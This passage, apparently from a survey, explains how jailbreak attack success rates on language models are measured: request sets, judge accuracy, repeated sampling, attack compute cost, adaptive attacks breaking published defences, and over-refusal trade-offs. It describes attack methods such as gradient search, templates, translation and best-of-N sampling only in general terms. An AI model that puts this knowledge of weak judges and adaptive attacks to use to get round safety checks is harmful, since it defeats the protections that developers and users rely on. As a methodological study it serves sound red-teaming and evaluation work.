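where $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on try $t$, and $J$ is the judge. Whoever runs the test chooses the requests, the judge, the number of tries and the attack. The formula also leaves out how much work each try took. Any of these choices can change the result as much as a new defence would.

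### The requests

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined the sets of harmful requests that researchers commonly use. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model's behaviour on that one topic counts 24 times. Other sets include questions that nobody could answer because they leave out necessary details, which lowers the ASR of every attack, and questions that models answer without any jailbreak, which raises it.

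Their own set has 313 requests in six categories. They checked that the major developers' models refused each one, and that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The one-hour limit makes responses easier to grade, but it excludes requests that need the specialised knowledge developers worry about most.

ASR also depends on the mix of topics in the test set. Suppose a model complies with 40% of requests for misinformation and 2% of requests about weapons. Its ASR is 21% if the set has equal numbers of each, but 5.8% if 90% of the requests are about weapons. Schwinn and colleagues add that some benchmarks count copyright violations as failures, although some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. A high ASR on copyright requests may therefore reflect a design choice rather than a weakness under attack. Reporting each category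 separately avoids both problems.

### String matching, classifiers and graded scores

The oldest kind of judge is a list of refusal phrases. If a response contains none of them, the attack counts as a success. This check takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same response, but it only detects the absence of a familiar refusal.

A classifier is a model trained on labelled responses to give a yes-or-no verdict, like the HarmBench judge. A graded score also measures how useful the answer is. StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built, first decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$). It then rates from 1 to 5 how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the response is, and combines the three:

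$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0. A vague answer with two ratings of 2 scores 0.25, and one with ratings of 4 and 5 scores 0.875. Researchers convert these scores to an ASR by choosing a threshold, often 0.5.

Souly and colleagues compared nine judges with people. Five labellers rated 1,361 responses that four models had given to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and the median rating served as the correct answer. These are the results for five of the judges, on a scale from 0 to 1:

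| Judge | Average excess over the human score | Average size of the error | Rank correlation with humans across jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted model | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

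String matching overstated the jailbreaks' success and tended to rank them in the wrong order. According to Souly and colleagues, this happens because jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse, so a jailbreak can be very good at preventing refusals but nearly useless for obtaining information.

Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case of disagreement between measures when they tested eight attacks on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Translating the requests into languages that are rare in training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to string matching, 62.7% according to a classifier, and 2.7% according to a larger model following StrongREJECT's instructions. Translation ranked first among the eight attacks on the first two measures and last on the third. On one model, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request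 back into English.

The graded judge is not always stricter than the classifier. For an attack based on fictional stories, the success rate was 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the graded judge.

The threshold for harm matters as much as the type of judge. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, put 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, sorted the responses into harmful, partly harmful, refused and confused. The other looked for refusal phrases and treated very short responses as refusals. The table gives ASR in percent for three of the models and for all seven together:

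| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | No refusal phrase | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.0 | 39.6 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 40.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2 | 16.8 | 1.6 |
| All seven | 29.1 | 27.0 | 2.6 |

The overall figures of 29.1% and 27.0% are close only by coincidence, as the results for individual models show. Llama 3.1 was far easier to jailbreak than Llama 3 when measured by the phrase list. Most of that gap arose because the list contained refusals with straight apostrophes, while Llama 3.1 often wrote "can't" with a curly one. Reclassifying the 49 refusals that the list missed for this reason would lower Llama 3.1's ASR from 40.8% to 21.2%.

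The 29.1% figure is also uncertain. After seeing the results, Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful responses, and they haven't yet validated the judge against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert labeller found much less harm.

### How accurate are the judges?

Judges that do well on older models can do badly on newer ones. Zhu and colleagues used the 800 responses they had labelled by hand to test three existing judges and their own. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels:

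| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 93.5 | 84.5 | 92.5 | 76.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 93.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 77.0 |
| StrongREJECT | 94.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues' judge | 94.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 86.0 |

Existing judges put the attack success rate on Gemma 2 at nearly 40%, when the true rate was about 10%. Their false positives came from incomplete and unfaithful answers, which are common on Gemma 2, and none were direct refusals. Zhu and colleagues think the judges' developers mostly worked with responses from older models, which gave such answers less often.

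Overall agreement with human labels is a poor guide to a judge's quality when successful attacks are rare. If 10% of attacks succeed, a judge that calls every response harmless agrees with the labels 90% of the time, which is higher than agreement of 76% to 86%. The judge's precision, the share of responses it flags that are harmful, is more useful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge catches nine of them but also flags 4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. It labels about 96% of the responses correctly, but only nine of the 49 it flags are harmful.

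This helps explain why two recent studies of judges reached such different conclusions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best was JADES, which breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It judged 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other correctly, compared with 89.5% and 93.0% for StrongREJECT. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found accuracies close to 50%.

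The second study had people label only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, then measured the accuracy of four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Using only flagged responses removes the plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. The low accuracy therefore means that judges are bad at checking another judge's positive verdicts, which are the only verdicts that add to an ASR. It doesn't mean that they are wrong about half of all responses.

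Human labellers judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% for the harmful responses.) Many of the responses came from attacks that make thousands of attempts, which give a judge many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. StrongREJECT's precision would be higher in an ordinary test.

The labels also follow different standards. Human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* assessed whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, while Zhu and colleagues required a complete and realistic answer. A judge that is accurate by one standard could therefore be inaccurate by the other. Each of Mu's two sets came from a team that had also proposed one of the six judges, though one of those judges, JADES, ranked first on both sets.

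*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying an attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision. In one comparison, an attack that samples many slightly altered prompts appeared strongest before this correction and ranked last after it. The correction accounts for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed.

Another suggestion is to collect several flagged responses per request before counting a success. With a precision of 22%, one flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, while five have a 71% chance of including at least one that is, if the judge's mistakes are independent. The mistakes often aren't independent, and on some requests the judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so adding more judges doesn't replace having people read a sample.

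### One response or a hundred

A prompt with an expected harm of 1% usually looks safe in a single test, but 100 independent draws give at least one harmful answer 63% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, 100 draws also give at least one apparent success 63% of the time. Testing with more samples therefore requires a judge with a lower false-positive rate. When Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 responses to each plain request from Llama 2 7B, string matching gave an ASR of 100%, twice the rate from their graded judge.

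The effect of extra samples also depends on how evenly harm is spread over the requests. Here are three invented models:

| Chance of a harmful answer | ASR with 1 response | ASR with 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 63% |
| 10% on a tenth of the requests, zero on the rest | 1% | 10% |
| 100% on a twentieth of the requests, zero on the rest | 5% | 5% |

The first two models have the same average expected harm, but a persistent attacker gets much more from the first. The third model looks worst when the test uses one response and best when it uses 100.

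Beyer and colleagues found such a reversal in real models. They ran a gradient-guided text search on 100 HarmBench requests, then scored either one response to the final prompt or 50. The figures are ASR in percent:

| Model | 1 response | 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B trained to recover from harmful openings | 4 | 52 |

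Of the first two models, Gemma seems more robust with one response but less robust with 50. The last model looks almost as safe as the one with circuit breakers until the test includes repeated tries. Beyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat sampling as part of the attack, because drawing another response takes far less computation than improving the prompt. For the same total computation, adding samples raised attack success rates by up to 37 percentage points.

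StrongREJECT was chosen as the judge because it raises few false alarms, and some of the responses were checked against human labels. But some of the rise in measured attack success between one and 50 responses could still be due to the judge's mistakes.

The returns from sampling eventually diminish. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the increase came from moving from a small to a moderate number of samples. One would expect this if some requests are easy to break and others nearly impossible. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to model how the unknown chance of success varies from request to request. The fitted curve can predict the success rate for more tries than anyone has made, but the prediction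 depends on the curve having the right shape near zero.

For smaller numbers of tries no curve is needed. If three of 100 sampled responses are harmful, the chance that a random ten of them include at least one is

$$1 - \binom{97}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 27\%.$$

A single run of 100 samples can provide the attack success rate (ASR) for every number of tries from 1 to 100. The rate for one try estimates the risk from using the prompt once, and the rate for 100 estimates the risk from an attacker willing to try 100 times.

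### The cost of an attack

Two attacks that each get ten tries may need very different amounts of work, and accounting for this can change which one does better. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna 7B. Under the original settings, the first attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher than the second's. When they limited both attacks to five responses per request, which also meant cutting the first attack from five parallel searches to one, its success rate was 50 points lower.

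Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attack's effort in computation instead of tries. They run an attack for up to ten steps and, after each step, record the share of requests broken so far and the average computation spent per request. Plotting the share against the computation gives a risk-compute curve, which shows how much computation the attack needs to break half the requests. This amount resembles the work factor in classical security, the effort needed to break a system.

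The table gives this computation, in trillions of arithmetic operations, and the ASR after ten steps on HarmBench. "Never" means that the attack didn't reach 50% within ten steps. The template attack wraps the request in ready-made text:

| Model | Gradient search: computation | Gradient search: ASR (%) | Templates: computation | Templates: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, no chat or safety training | 59 | 100 | 9 | 100 |
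| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning | never | 31 | 52 | 50 |
| Tulu 3 8B, then DPO | 521 | 52 | 41 | 67 |
| Tulu 3 8B, then reinforcement learning | 504 | 54 | 26 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 99 | 8 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 73 | 23 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | never | 36 | 21 | 86 |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 189 | 67 | 25 | 83 |

A single ASR does not show how much computation an attack needs. On the first model, both attacks have an ASR of 100%, but the gradient search needs over six times as much computation as the other attack to break half the requests.

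Measuring success at only one level of computation can also hide a change in which model is more robust. When another language model rewrote the request, the ordinary Qwen3 4B was more robust than the safety-trained version at low levels of computation but less robust at high ones. After ten steps, the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary model and 75% against the safety-trained one. Someone who tested only at ten steps would conclude that safety training helped, but someone who stopped after one or two might conclude the opposite.

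When Ehghaghi and colleagues found prompts on a small open model and tried them on Qwen3 8B, the success curve rose quickly and then flattened at 15%, so more computation of the same kind would probably not have helped the attacker.

Gradient search needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest one. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model, and only a little of it reflects greater resistance.

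The absolute values in the table are also doubtful. By the paper's formula, one verdict from its 8-billion-parameter judge should take about 29 trillion operations, which is more than several of the table's totals. Comparisons within the table are safer to rely on than the values themselves.

Researchers disagree about how much the cost of an attack should count. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker has ample computation, and argue that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on ordinary hardware isn't secure in any strong sense.

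The amounts in the table are small by that standard. The gradient-search experiments took three to ten processor-hours for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. Making an attack take ten times as much computation still helps against people who try once and give up, but it would hardly delay a determined attacker. The count of operations also leaves out human time, which matters more for many of the best attacks.

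### Adaptive attacks and the any-attack rate

A low ASR may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. Schwinn and colleagues describe two bounds on how badly a model can fail. An attack gives a lower bound, and a mathematical certificate would give an upper bound. Certificates exist for small image classifiers, but the methods don't scale to language models. Tests of language models therefore provide only the lower bound, which stronger attacks can only raise.

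Nasr and colleagues tuned known kinds of attack to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including circuit breakers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences work by adding instructions to the prompt. Against these, a fixed set of older attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an attack tuned to the defence succeeded over 95% of the time.

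Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring, so judge error can't explain the gap. They also warn that their figures aren't comparable between defences, because they tested each defence using the set-up from its original paper. The results don't show which of the 12 defences is best, or how much effort an attacker needs to break each one.

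Most of the training methods covered so far have been tested only against attacks designed for other models or against unmodified standard searches. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The attackers that Shah and colleagues trained against each of their defended models provide better evidence than a long list of fixed prompts.

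The any-attack rate applies the same reasoning to individual requests. If $b_{ia}$ is 1 when attack $a$ breaks request $i$ and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_a\, b_{ia}.$$

Three attacks with an ASR of 10% each have an any-attack rate of 10% if they break the same requests, and 30% if they break entirely different ones. Their average ASR is 10% in both cases. A real attacker can switch methods, so the any-attack rate is closer than the average to what the defender needs to know.

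The any-attack rate depends on the list of attacks and can only rise as the list grows, as it did when the DAT study added a single new attack, so rates from tests with different lists are not comparable. It also adds up the judge's errors, because a false alarm on any one attack counts as a success. If the judge wrongly records a success on 2% of requests for each of seven attacks, independently of the others, the any-attack rate would be 13% for a model that never fails.

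Over-refusal must be reported alongside the any-attack rate, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Niloy and Rahaman's most effective defence, for example, was a reminder to refuse harmful requests, placed before every prompt. It reduced the number of successful attacks, out of 20, from ten to two on Mistral 7B and from nine to one on Llama 3.1 8B. But they didn't measure how often it made the models refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell whether the models got better at recognising harmful requests or just refused more requests of every kind.

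Three other defences were tested on harmless prompts, but only ten. A filter that blocks one harmless prompt in ten would have about a 35% chance of blocking none in such a test. Measuring over-refusal well takes as many prompts as measuring robustness, and they should include harmless requests that resemble the attacks. When two defences differ in both over-refusal and robustness, the fairest comparison adjusts them to refuse harmless prompts equally often and then compares their any-attack rates.

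### A test of three frontier models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. An uncensored open model generated the attacks. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges, each from a different company, called the response harmful.

All three models faced two kinds of attack: a search that revises its prompts after seeing the model's replies, and a single persuasive rewording. The last two columns leave out prompts that the model didn't answer at all. The figures are ASR in percent:

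| Model | Both attacks | Search | Persuasion | Search, answered prompts only | Persuasion, answered prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.8 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| Fable 5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 9.5 |

These rates are far below those for undefended open models, but each model still gave hundreds of harmful answers. The newest of the three did worst overall. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under the search attack mostly because it replied to only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus. For a developer, no reply to a harmful request is a success, so the first three columns measure the protection users actually encounter. Every request in the test was harmful, so the results don't show whether Fable 5 also leaves harmless requests unanswered.

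The results for Fable 5.1 aren't directly comparable, because Franco tested it some months later with a newer attacker model, and a different model scored the replies during the search. Some of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness may come from a stronger attack.

Measured attack success depends heavily on the judges, even for frontier models. Of the same 6,840 responses, the panel's most lenient judge rated 20% harmful and its harshest rated 67% harmful. Requiring four votes removed between 6% and 85% of the successes that the first-stage scorer had flagged, depending on the model and the attack. The panel saw only flagged responses, so it couldn't recover harmful answers that the scorer had missed.

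### Simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues think the field tries to measure too much at once. A typical test combines a broad set of harms, an attack that optimises a proxy, and a language model as the judge. If the attack success rate falls, any of the three could be responsible. They would like some researchers to work on narrow problems with clear answers, using open models and shared leaderboards, while others study the full problem.

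One proposal is to test attacks with simple requests, such as telling a model to use a slur. A program can detect a slur far more reliably than a judge can recognise harmful advice, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's definition of harm. Another is to compare attack algorithms by how well they optimise a stated quantity, such as the probability of a fixed response, without judging the output. A third is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. The tester then knows that a successful prompt exists, so any failure to find it must be due to the search.

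The probability of a fixed response is a fair way to compare two searches that both try to raise it, but as a measure of a defence it has the same faults as the target-likelihood loss. The secret-key test avoids these faults because the model either reveals the key or doesn't.

Schwinn and colleagues also present the main objection to their position, that narrow measures can miss real harm. Image classifiers that withstood small, bounded changes to pixels still failed when the colours or the weather in the picture changed. People discovered that polite or past-tense rewordings could jailbreak language models, which the automated attacks of the time had missed. Real attackers face filters and monitoring as well as a model, and may find weaknesses in how these parts work together. A defence could do well on tests involving slurs and secret keys but still fail against rewordings and attacks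 on the wider system.

The benchmark that accompanies *A Coin Flip for Safety* involves the same trade-off. Keeping only the 41 HarmBench requests that judges handled most consistently raised their average accuracy from 57% to 70%. But judges tend to recognise subtle propaganda less reliably than explicit violence, so the benchmark may leave out the harms that are hardest to recognise.

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences for language models. Earlier that year, Schwinn and colleagues had predicted that few outside researchers would break such defences, as others had done for image classifiers, because the attacks take so much computation and manual work. That prediction was too pessimistic, but Nasr's team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran a competition with over 500 participants. Few university groups would have the resources to repeat this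 for every new defence, which is the strongest practical reason to also want tests that need less computation and labour.
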